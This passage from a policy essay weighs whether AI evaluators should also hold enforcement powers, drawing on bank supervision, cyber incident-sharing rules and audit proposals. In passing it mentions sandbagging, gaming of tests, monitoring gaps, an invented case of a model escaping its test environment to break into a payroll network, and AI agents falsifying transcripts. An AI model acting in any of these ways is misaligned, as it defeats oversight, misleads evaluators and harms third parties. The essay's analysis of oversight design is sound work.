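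If evaluation is separated from enforcement, an evaluator inside the company might learn of a document that she has no power to demand, while the regulator who could demand it doesn't know it exists. If the evaluator worked for the regulator and had its powers, she could hear an engineer mention an unfamiliar model at lunch and demand its test results that afternoon.

The best reply is that evaluators need a right of access, which a legislature can grant without letting them punish what they find. Accident investigators in the United States and health investigators in England can already compel evidence, although they cannot fine an airline or a hospital. Someone must be able to penalise a company that refuses access, but a court could do that.

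Legal access also has limits. The EU's AI Office can demand documents and evaluate models, but an evaluator with those powers might still have missed the setting that made Anthropic's system misclassify its own agents' traffic. Although she can demand a file she has heard of, she cannot demand that an engineer tell her which obscure setting worries him, and he may not volunteer it if he thinks doing so could cost his employer millions.

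### Warnings that nobody has to heed

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024) makes the second argument most strongly. The institute, a British research body, spoke to dozens of people who work on AI evaluation. It reported in May 2024 that three of the four major developers had failed to give Britain's government testers the early access the testers had requested. Because the testers could not block a release, the institute compared their work to testing drugs against standards set by the manufacturer, with a regulator that cannot refuse approval. It called evaluation "meaningless" without the power to block dangerous models or remove unsafe products from sale.

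Such evaluation could do harm if it makes people less careful. A speaker in *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, warns of "checkbox exercises that provide false confidence". A company can truthfully announce that outsiders tested its model, and few customers will ask whether it fixed the problems those outsiders found. Developers have since given Britain's testers more early access, but the testers have not gained the power to intervene. In August 2025, the Ada Lovelace Institute was still asking the government what powers regulators would have, according to MLex's *UK AI bill must address who defines AI safety, think tank says* (2025).

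Evaluators without enforcement power sometimes change what companies do. Brundage and colleagues point out that, before releasing their models, developers fixed safety problems found by British and American government testers. But these developers had chosen to take part, and the problems may have been easy to fix. A company has much less reason to fix a problem if doing so would delay its most profitable product by six months.

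Somebody must be able to act on an evaluator's findings, but it need not be the evaluator. In the institute's own example, drug companies usually run the clinical trials, while the regulator judges the results and decides whether to approve the drug. A government could let one body test AI models and another block their release. The government would then have to decide which findings the second body receives.

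### Silicon Valley Bank's 31 open warnings

Examiners who have enforcement power may not use it. Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian lender to technology companies, failed on 10 March 2023 after depositors rushed to withdraw their money. The Federal Reserve had issued 54 supervisory findings to the bank and its parent company since 2019. According to the summary of the Federal Reserve's review (2023), 31 warnings were still open when the bank failed, three times the average for similar banks.

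Some of the warnings concerned the weaknesses that caused the bank to fail. In January 2023, supervisors planned to leave its governance rating at "Deficient-1" and to lower its rating for sensitivity to interest rates. The Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics*, part of the same review, records that the group overseeing large banks had no concerns about those ratings. Examiners had therefore seen much of the problem two months before the collapse, but the review found that they had not understood how serious it was.

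The regulators were slow to move from warnings to sanctions. In a letter that the Federal Reserve (2023) later released, they told the bank they would soon begin an "informal, non-public" enforcement action to hold its board and executives accountable. They started work on the action in August 2022. *Key Takeaways From Regulatory Review of Bank Failures* reports that the US Government Accountability Office found it unfinished when the bank failed. The Federal Reserve's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2023), which was to set out the bank's obligations, was still a draft on the day the bank closed. Michael Barr, who led the review, wrote in its covering letter that supervisors "failed to take forceful enough action" (Federal Reserve (2023)).

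One reason for the delay was pressure on supervisors to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher burden of proof before acting, which the review describes in a passage quoted in bankregblog's *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*. Combining the two jobs could cause similar delays. An evaluator who only warns can speak up when she is fairly sure, but if her warning may lead to a sanction, her superiors may want evidence that would survive a challenge, and the warning would come later.

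A witness gave the House Oversight Committee (2023) another explanation, that examiners already had considerable powers but their work had come to resemble management consulting. He wanted them to concentrate on the main financial risks. If he was right, tougher sanctions would have helped less than better judgement about which risks to examine.

Secrecy also kept depositors and investors from pressing the bank to act on the 31 warnings. Publishing them might have made managers fix the problems sooner, or it might have started the run earlier.

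The case is weak evidence about candour because the published findings mostly cover what supervisors did with the facts they had rather than what the bank hid. It also cannot show how often bank supervision works, because the same secrecy hides from the public the problems that examiners persuade banks to fix.

### One team of testers or two?

Few people can test the most advanced AI systems. Britain's government institute, UK AISI, had just over 30 technical researchers in May 2024, according to its *Fourth progress report*, and described its evaluation team as one of the largest in the world. A second public body would have to compete with the institute, private evaluators and developers for the same people.

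Stein and colleagues assume that testing one model for one kind of threat could take up to a dozen people. Testing one model from each of five developers for three threats at the same time could then take up to 180. If a separate enforcer repeated every test, it would need up to 180 more. Each developer's engineers would also have to explain the same systems twice, and two groups of outsiders could leak its secrets instead of one.

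The enforcer can avoid this duplication if it has access to the evaluator's results. It could then employ mostly lawyers and investigators, with a few technical staff to check the evidence. It would need its own full testing team only if an information barrier blocked that access. The shortage of experts is therefore a stronger reason to let the two bodies share information than to combine them in one organisation.

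Combining evaluation and enforcement also takes up experts' time. After a tester finds a fault that leads to a fine, she may spend months defending her measurements against the company's experts instead of testing the next model. And if only one body tests every developer, there may be nobody else to catch what it misses.

### What nine industries suggest about public testing

Stein and colleagues studied who should test AI, but not who should punish violations. They compared oversight in nine settings, including aircraft safety, medical software, company accounts, radio devices and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants. For each they recorded who designs the checks, who collects the evidence and who judges it.

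Public bodies did more of this work where an accident could seriously harm outsiders, the risks were uncertain, the information was sensitive and checking a company's claims was expensive. They also did more where a few companies dominated the market. Public bodies were heavily involved in aviation and nuclear cybersecurity, while private firms did most of the checking of radio devices, which are numerous and relatively harmless.

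Advanced AI resembles the first group if its risks are as severe as many researchers fear. The study therefore recommends that public bodies take part directly in the most sensitive model tests, especially those that require access to a model's inner workings. Under public supervision, private auditors could handle more standardised work, such as reviews of company governance and tests that need only a model's answers.

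Stein and colleagues estimated how many staff this would take by scaling the staffing of other regulators to the size of the American AI industry, which they put at $25 billion in 2024. Scaling from aviation gave 600 to 900 people, from medical devices 100 to 200, and from nuclear cybersecurity 1,250 to 2,000, although the real nuclear programme employs about 40. The wide range shows that the method is rough, and Stein and colleagues warn that an industry's size may not match its demand for audits.

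The study also describes what governments do but doesn't measure whether it works. A government might take over testing in a dangerous industry for political reasons and do it badly.

Stein and colleagues leave enforcement out of their analysis for brevity, but they advise regulators to consider linking audit results to enforcement. They support public testers with extensive access, and such testers can operate with or without enforcement power, as Britain's institute and the EU's AI Office show.

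### Evaluators who need to be invited back

A volunteer evaluator has a reason to go easy on a company, because the company can decline to invite her again if it dislikes her report. The three investigators of the Hugging Face attack admitted that a related worry had affected their judgement calls. Brundage and colleagues note that evaluators depend on companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for money. Even an auditor whose fee does not depend on the findings hopes for the next contract. An official with a legal right of entry would not need the company's invitation.

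But an evaluator can gain that independence without the power to punish. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors reported pollution more truthfully, and the factories they audited polluted less. The auditors could not fine anyone, although the state regulator that received their reports could act against the factories.

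Enforcement power does not guarantee toughness either. In 2009, after the financial crisis, David Beim, a finance professor, reviewed bank supervision for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. He found that its supervisors had deferred too much to the banks and had pursued problems less forcefully as a result. They had a legal right to be in the banks, but they relied on bank staff for information and worked beside them every day. Evaluators embedded at AI developers could be influenced in the same way, even if they had enforcement power.

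### A private audit that includes evaluation

Brundage and colleagues try to reduce this dependence while keeping the work mostly private. In their scheme, one engagement covers both evaluation and audit. The auditor's criteria include the developer's policies, the law and industry best practice. A lead auditor takes responsibility for the whole conclusion and can hire specialists for subjects such as biological weapons.

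The scheme has four levels of assurance, which differ in how far the auditor has to trust the company:

| Level | What the auditor relies on | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Largely the company's own statements, over a few weeks or months | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2 | Mainly direct evidence, gathered over several months | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Access to all relevant activities, with monitoring over several years | Several million dollars a year |
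| 4 | Evidence strong enough to expose even well-funded deception | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues consider the third level very difficult today and the fourth infeasible. To reach them, auditors would need ways to discover what a company had not disclosed. They could account for its computing power to expose a hidden training run, sample its logs at random and reward employees who report omissions. Auditors would then depend less on a developer's candour, much as bank examiners do because they have legal access.

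If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditor would assume the worst, as the regulator does in Milgrom's model of disclosure. That gives a private auditor some leverage, as long as customers, insurers or officials care about her conclusion.

Governments would set minimum standards and provide "backstop enforcement". A new non-profit body, modelled on the one that oversees American accounting firms, would inspect the auditors. It could fine careless auditors, withdraw their accreditation or refer serious cases to the authorities. The scheme leaves punishing developers to regulators, partly so that no single institution has too much control over AI.

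Combining evaluation with audit could still affect what a developer is willing to say. The full report would go to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators. An engineer who helped an auditor explore an odd behaviour in a model might later see it reported there as a breach of company policy.

### When a test score carries a fine

Another difficulty with combining evaluation and enforcement is that AI tests are still unreliable. UK AISI has called model evaluation "a new and rapidly evolving science". Accountants share rules for valuing a bank's capital, even when it is hard to value, but AI evaluators have no comparable rules for measuring how dangerous a model is.

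Suppose the law requires a safeguard to block at least 95% of harmful requests, and an evaluator tests it with 200 of them. A safeguard that truly blocks exactly 95% would still let more than ten through about four times in ten by chance, and its developer would owe a fine. One that blocks only 93% would pass about one time in six. A larger test would reduce these errors, but the developer could still argue that the evaluator had chosen unrealistic requests or the wrong version of the model.

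A fine would also encourage developers to train for the test. The Ada Lovelace Institute warns that a company can train its model on the questions evaluators will use, or choose tests the model does well on. Either can raise the model's score without making it safer. Brundage and colleagues call this an example of Goodhart's law, which says that once people have to meet a target, they work on the measure instead of what it was supposed to measure. They want developers to promise not to keep or train on test material without the auditor's consent. They also suggest planting distinctive data in the tests so that auditors can detect whether a model has learned from it.

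Those precautions work less well if the model itself does badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. A developer facing a large fine if its model has dangerous abilities would have less reason to investigate sandbagging, as in the earlier example of the monitoring fault.

A legislature could avoid much of this by punishing developers for making false statements or refusing access, but not for poor results. It is usually easier to prove that a developer withheld a log or lied about a test than that its model is too dangerous. The EU's AI Act already allows fines for misleading answers and for denying access to a model. An evaluator with only these powers could insist on seeing the evidence, and the developer could show her a bad score without being fined for it.

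This approach would miss a developer that avoided testing, so the law would also have to require certain tests and punish developers for skipping them. It would also have to deal with a developer that honestly reports a serious danger and carries on anyway. The law could follow bank supervision, where the first warning carries no fine but sets a deadline for the repair, and a company that misses the deadline is penalised. The developer could still dispute whether its repair had worked, so the fine would again depend on measurement, but the developer would have had time to fix the fault first.

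## How can serious findings reach an enforcer without discouraging disclosure?

An enforcer has to hear about a fault to act on it, but a developer may show the evaluator fewer faults if it expects all of them to reach the enforcer. Laws and contracts can limit which findings the evaluator passes on, or what the enforcer may do with them. Cybersecurity agencies already use several such rules, because the victim of a hack needs the government's help but may have broken the law by protecting its customers' data poorly.

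### Five rules, from least to most sharing

Under the most secretive rule, the evaluator passes on nothing unless the developer agrees. Inside Privacy's *ICO encourages organizations to cooperate with NCSC* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which helps organisations deal with cyberattacks, has promised this to the companies it works with. Without their consent, it will not share what it learns from them about an incident with the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which can fine companies for failing to protect personal data. The law firm Slaughter and May reports that the National Crime Agency has made the same promise. Under such a rule, an AI developer would decide what the evaluator told the regulator, and would always know what was passed on because the evaluator would have to ask first. The developer could refuse whenever a finding was serious, leaving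 the evaluator aware of a danger to other people and unable to warn them.

An evaluator could instead send the regulator anonymised summaries, for example that three of the five developers she had examined ran monitors with the same gap. Michael Edgar reports in the technology publication Digit that the ICO sends the NCSC incident information in this form. The evaluator would choose what to include and could show developers the summary first. A regulator could use the summary to decide which rules to tighten, but not to make a particular company fix its monitor. With so few developers, an enforcer might guess which one a summary described, and a developer could use that risk as an excuse to have everything useful removed.

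As an exception, the ICO shares the details of a specific incident when the matter is of national significance. This is a simple version of referral above a danger threshold. The evaluator decides whether a finding crosses a threshold that someone else set in advance, and the rule can require her to tell the developer before she refers it. The FRONTIER Act's compulsory referral of imminent catastrophic risks would work this way. A vague threshold is easy to abuse, because an evaluator who wants to be invited back may decide that a serious fault falls just short of it, and one who fears blame may refer everything.

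Under a limited-use rule, findings can be shared more widely, but the law restricts what recipients do with them. Australia adopted one in 2024 for companies that voluntarily report cyber incidents to the Australian Signals Directorate, its cyber intelligence agency, or to the National Cyber Security Coordinator. The statute lets the directorate's staff pass the information on only for permitted cyber security purposes (Federal Register of Legislation, 2024). According to the law firm HSF Kramer's *Australia's 2024 cyber security reforms* (2024), agencies cannot reuse the information for enforcement, except under some criminal laws, and courts generally cannot admit it as evidence. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Limited use obligation is now law* (2024) adds that the protection also covers information the agency gathers or prepares with the company's consent, which would be a close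 equivalent of an AI evaluator's notes.

Under a limited-use rule, the legislature decides what may happen to a finding, and the developer knows the terms before it talks. The National Office of Cyber Security (2026) says the aim is to give companies the confidence to come forward early. But a company could volunteer its most damaging records hoping to make them harder to use against it, and an official could quietly tell a colleague in enforcement where to look.

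With full sharing, the enforcer can read everything and use it as evidence, as the EU's AI Office can. The enforcer decides what to do with each finding, and the developer may not learn of a case against it until a formal notice arrives. An enforcer could abuse this by choosing the evaluator's questions, turning a visit the developer had accepted as research into a search for evidence.

### Protecting information and protecting conduct

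Even if a rule protects information about a breach, an enforcer can still punish the breach. Suppose an evaluator's file shows that a developer broke a safety rule. An enforcer that may not use the file can still demand the developer's own logs, question witnesses and fine the developer for the same breach. The Australian rule allows this, and the Australian Signals Directorate tells companies that regulators and police can still use their own powers to seek information about an incident.

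Protection of conduct goes further, because the enforcer cannot impose the usual penalty no matter how it learned of the breach. Pilots who report to NASA can get this kind of protection from the FAA. Australia's Department of Home Affairs rejected general protection from legal liability as "out of step" with what the public expects of companies, according to iStart's *Privacy watchdog flags concerns over cyber sharing block*.

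Whether the law protects the information or the conduct changes what a developer gains by disclosing a fault. In the earlier example, an inspector had a one-in-four chance of finding the fault and the fine was $60 million, so a developer that said nothing expected to pay $15 million. With full sharing, telling the evaluator makes the fine certain, which costs the developer another $45 million. If the law protects only the information, the developer expects to pay $15 million whether or not it discloses the fault. If the law protects the conduct, disclosure reduces the fine to zero, which gives the developer more reason to disclose the fault but less reason to prevent it.

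This assumes that nothing leaks from the evaluator's file. If a hint raised the inspector's chance of finding the fault to 40%, the developer would expect to pay $24 million, and talking would cost it $9 million. A law can prevent this by also barring evidence that an enforcer found because of the file, as the FAA's rule on pilots' reports does. But if the enforcer has seen the file, the developer can claim that everything the enforcer found later came from it, and a rule that protects the information starts, in effect, to protect the conduct. Enforcers could answer that claim better if they kept dated records of their own leads and never let their investigators see the file.

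### Safe harbours for evaluators

The term "safe harbour" can also refer to protection for evaluators, who may face more risk from the developer than from any regulator. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) write in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that companies' terms of service often forbid independent safety research. A researcher who exposes a flaw can lose her account or face legal action. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a safe harbour for independent AI evaluation. Bommasani and colleagues support the idea and distinguish it from proposals to protect developers.

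Evaluators a developer invites may also need protection. Charnock and colleagues suggest a contract in which the developer promises not to take legal action over good-faith work within the agreed scope, or over findings reported through the agreed process. An evaluator who went outside those limits would lose the protection. The contract would give evaluators less reason to soften their conclusions, but it would not protect the developer from a fine.

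*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 experts, where participants suggested safe harbours for developers, evaluators and government bodies that reveal a risk before anyone has a fix for it. They also wanted a trusted third party, outside both government and industry, to handle the information, and cited NASA's reporting scheme as a model. A law that protected all these groups would need to specify what it protected each from.

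### From the safety executive to the government

Charnock and colleagues set out four options for who should hear about a serious finding from an embedded assessment. The simplest is to have no formal procedure, and METR's pilot at Anthropic in March seems to have worked this way. One bug METR identified had left some of Anthropic's agents' activity unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it in less than 24 hours. But METR's public report describes no procedure for what would have happened if Anthropic had refused to fix it.

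A developer could instead name a senior employee, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who must review the findings and answer for the company's response. That person may want to play down bad news, or may lack the authority to order an expensive repair. The evaluator could then take the findings to the board or another oversight body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. This helps only if the body is independent of management and can make management act.

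The last option is for the evaluator to write a separate, largely unredacted report for a government body. The contract would name the body in advance, set the threshold for reporting to it, and specify what the evaluator still had to leave out. Charnock and colleagues expect that the prospect of such a report would make some developers less willing to take part, so they recommend starting with the executive and the board, and adding the government for particularly serious concerns that both have failed to resolve.

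They deliberately leave open which findings should trigger escalation, although evaluators and developers are likely to disagree about that. Going through each level in turn also takes time that someone already in danger may not have.

Charnock and colleagues propose that individual evaluators keep any legal right to report wrongdoing to the authorities, regardless of their contract. That right may be narrow. Bommasani and colleagues point out that most whistleblower laws cover employees, and that legislators would have to decide whether to include contractors. Many of these laws also focus on illegal acts, but a developer can create a serious risk by violating its own safety policy without breaking the law.

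### What the public may read

Charnock and colleagues also describe four levels of public disclosure: nothing, a statement that an assessment took place, a summary of the findings, and a detailed report with supporting evidence. Developers will more readily accept the levels that disclose less. But a bare statement could mislead people who take the evaluators' presence as proof that the company is safe. An "exit clause" carries the same risk, because it would let the developer block publication of the findings and reveal only the purpose and dates of the visit.

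They recommend detailed reports at least every three months. The developer would have a limited time to correct factual errors and ask for redactions. Redactions could cover narrow categories of sensitive information, but not findings that merely made the developer look bad. The evaluator would have the final say over the text and would tell readers whether a redaction affected her conclusions. The developer would then publish its own response, with a plan for the recommendations it accepted and reasons for declining the others.

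Even so, a developer might press an evaluator to leave out a near miss that exposed an important weakness, on the grounds that it harmed nobody. And once she publishes a finding, an information barrier mainly protects her unpublished material, such as her interview notes and the names of the engineers who helped her.

### Why a contract cannot guarantee secrecy

In July 2019 the bank Capital One discovered that someone had gained access to personal data on about 106 million people in the United States and Canada. Its outside lawyers hired the cybersecurity firm Mandiant to investigate and report to them. When customers sued the bank and asked for Mandiant's report, Capital One argued that it was "work product", material prepared because of a lawsuit, which American courts usually let a party keep from its opponents.

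In May 2020, a magistrate judge ordered the bank to hand over the report. The court put the order on hold while it considered the bank's objections, according to Hunton's *Forensic report deemed not privileged*, but a district judge upheld it in June. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Court Compels the Production of Cybersecurity Firm's Incident Response Report* (2020) describes a two-part test. Litigation had to be a real likelihood when Mandiant wrote the report, and it was. The bank also had to show that Mandiant would have written a substantially different report, or none, without the prospect of a lawsuit, but it did not.

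Capital One had already contracted with Mandiant for identical services before the breach. It first paid for the work from a fund for "business critical" expenses and later reclassified the cost as legal. The report also went to the bank's board, its regulators, its external auditor and about 50 employees outside the legal department. The judge accepted this wide circulation as evidence that the report served more than a legal purpose.

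An AI evaluator's report would be even harder to defend as work product. A developer invites her to look for safety faults whether or not anyone sues, often under an agreement that predates any incident, and engineers need her report to fix what she finds. If she also sends it to a regulator in confidence, the developer could have a weaker case for withholding it from private plaintiffs. The Capital One order is one trial court's decision on particular facts and does not bind other courts. But a contract between a developer and an evaluator cannot stop a judge from making a similar order, whereas a statute like Australia's can bar courts from admitting the information.

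Capital One warned that the order would discourage companies from arranging for investigators in advance, or encourage them to hire ones who did not know their systems. The judge replied that companies could use separate teams or contracts for the legal work. Sullivan & Cromwell suggest that companies limit who sees an investigator's report outside the legal department, and consider whether they need one at all. Those precautions might help a company in court, but they would keep a safety report from the people who could act on it.

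### Day four: an undisclosed break-in

In an invented example, an evaluator on day four of a three-week assessment reads in a log that a model taking a hacking test escaped its test environment ten days earlier and entered a payroll company's network. The developer stopped the test but has not told the company, and a password the model stole still works there. The example assumes that no other law requires the developer to report the break-in and that a regulator can fine it for careless testing. Under every rule, the evaluator first tells the developer's safety executive.

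| Rule | When the government learns | When the victim gets a warning |
|---|---|---|
| No sharing | Perhaps never | If and when the developer chooses |
| Referral of any undisclosed break-in, after giving the developer a day to warn the victim | Day five, if the developer has not warned the victim | Day five from the developer, or day six from the regulator |
| Limited use | Day four, when a cyber response team gets her file | Day five, from the response team |
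| Full sharing | Day four, when the regulator gets her file | Probably day five, but the regulator may wait |

If the evaluator shared nothing with the enforcer, the developer's managers might warn the payroll company at once to limit the damage, or they might wait for their lawyers to decide. The evaluator could complain to the board and then resign, but the password would still work. Next time, the developer would not worry much about letting her read its logs, but it would also know that it could delay telling a victim.

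The effect of referral depends on the threshold. The one in the table covers this break-in and gives the developer a strong reason to warn the victim within a day. If evaluators had to refer only imminent catastrophes, as under the FRONTIER Act, a break-in at one payroll company would almost certainly not qualify, and the victim would be no better off than if evaluators shared nothing. After a referral under the broader threshold, the developer would expect the evaluator to report hidden break-ins but little else. It could still speak freely about weaknesses in its monitor, and it would have good reason to warn victims before she arrived.

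Under a limited-use rule, the payroll company learns of the break-in on day five and can check its own records. It may then complain to the regulator, which can fine the developer based on those records without seeing the evaluator's file. But if the law also bars evidence found because of her file, the developer's lawyers will argue that the payroll company would never have looked without the warning. The law would need to establish in advance that a victim can always use its own records. The developer would then expect that its conversations with the evaluator couldn't be used in court, but that other evidence of the break-in could.

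With full sharing, the regulator can order the developer to warn the victim, and can use the log and the evaluator's notes to fine the developer. The regulator might delay the warning for a few days if it feared that the developer would destroy evidence. At the next evaluation, the developer might send a lawyer to every interview and keep less detailed logs, so the evaluator could reach day four without learning of a break-in.

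Anonymised summaries would not help the payroll company, because a quarterly count of break-ins would arrive too late and would not name it.

Rules can separate warning the victim from giving evidence to an enforcer. One rule could require the evaluator to make sure the victim is warned within a day, and leave punishment to any of the other rules. Bommasani and colleagues propose a related system that would send outsiders' findings to everyone who may need to act on them, not only to the developer.

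### When protection should give way

Imminent danger is the strongest reason to break confidentiality. NASA otherwise keeps pilots' reports confidential, but it passes on reports of accidents and crimes with the names attached. An AI evaluator often cannot tell how likely a disaster is. She could more easily apply a threshold based on facts she can check, such as whether an agent still has access to someone else's network. She will sometimes be wrong, so whoever first receives her finding should be able to order a short pause while experts check it, and any fine can wait until they finish.

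A fault that isn't urgent when the evaluator finds it can become an emergency if the developer doesn't repair it. The law could protect each finding for a fixed period, say 60 days, after which the evaluator would have to refer any unrepaired fault to the enforcer. The developer would know the deadline from the start and could keep the finding protected by repairing the fault in time. However, Charnock and colleagues point out that an evaluator who has left may not know whether the company fixed anything until her next visit. Someone would also have to test the repair and decide whether a similar fault in the next model counted as new.

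Protection exists to encourage candour, so a developer that deliberately deceives the evaluator has a weak claim to it. Australia makes a comparable exception. The National Office of Cyber Security warns that officials may use what a company has told the Coordinator to investigate whether it broke the rules of the reporting scheme itself. But false records do not prove that the developer lied. Its AI agents may have falsified them, as OpenAI's did with some of the transcripts that investigators read after the Hugging Face attack. Somebody other than the evaluator should therefore decide whether there was deceit. The developer should lose protection only for the evidence of the deceit. Otherwise, one manager's dishonesty could expose every engineer who told the truth.

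Publication is harder to resolve, because the public cannot learn of a fault without enforcers and plaintiffs learning of it too. In their paper on internal deployments, Charnock and colleagues suggest giving some commercially sensitive facts to auditors and regulators first and publishing them after a short delay. A similar delay would give a developer time to repair a fault before attackers read about it, though it would not prevent a lawsuit. A legislature could bar the published report from evidence but let an enforcer prove the facts in other ways, much as American law treats the conclusions of air accident investigators. The developer would still face the reaction of customers who learn of the fault, which no rule of evidence can prevent.
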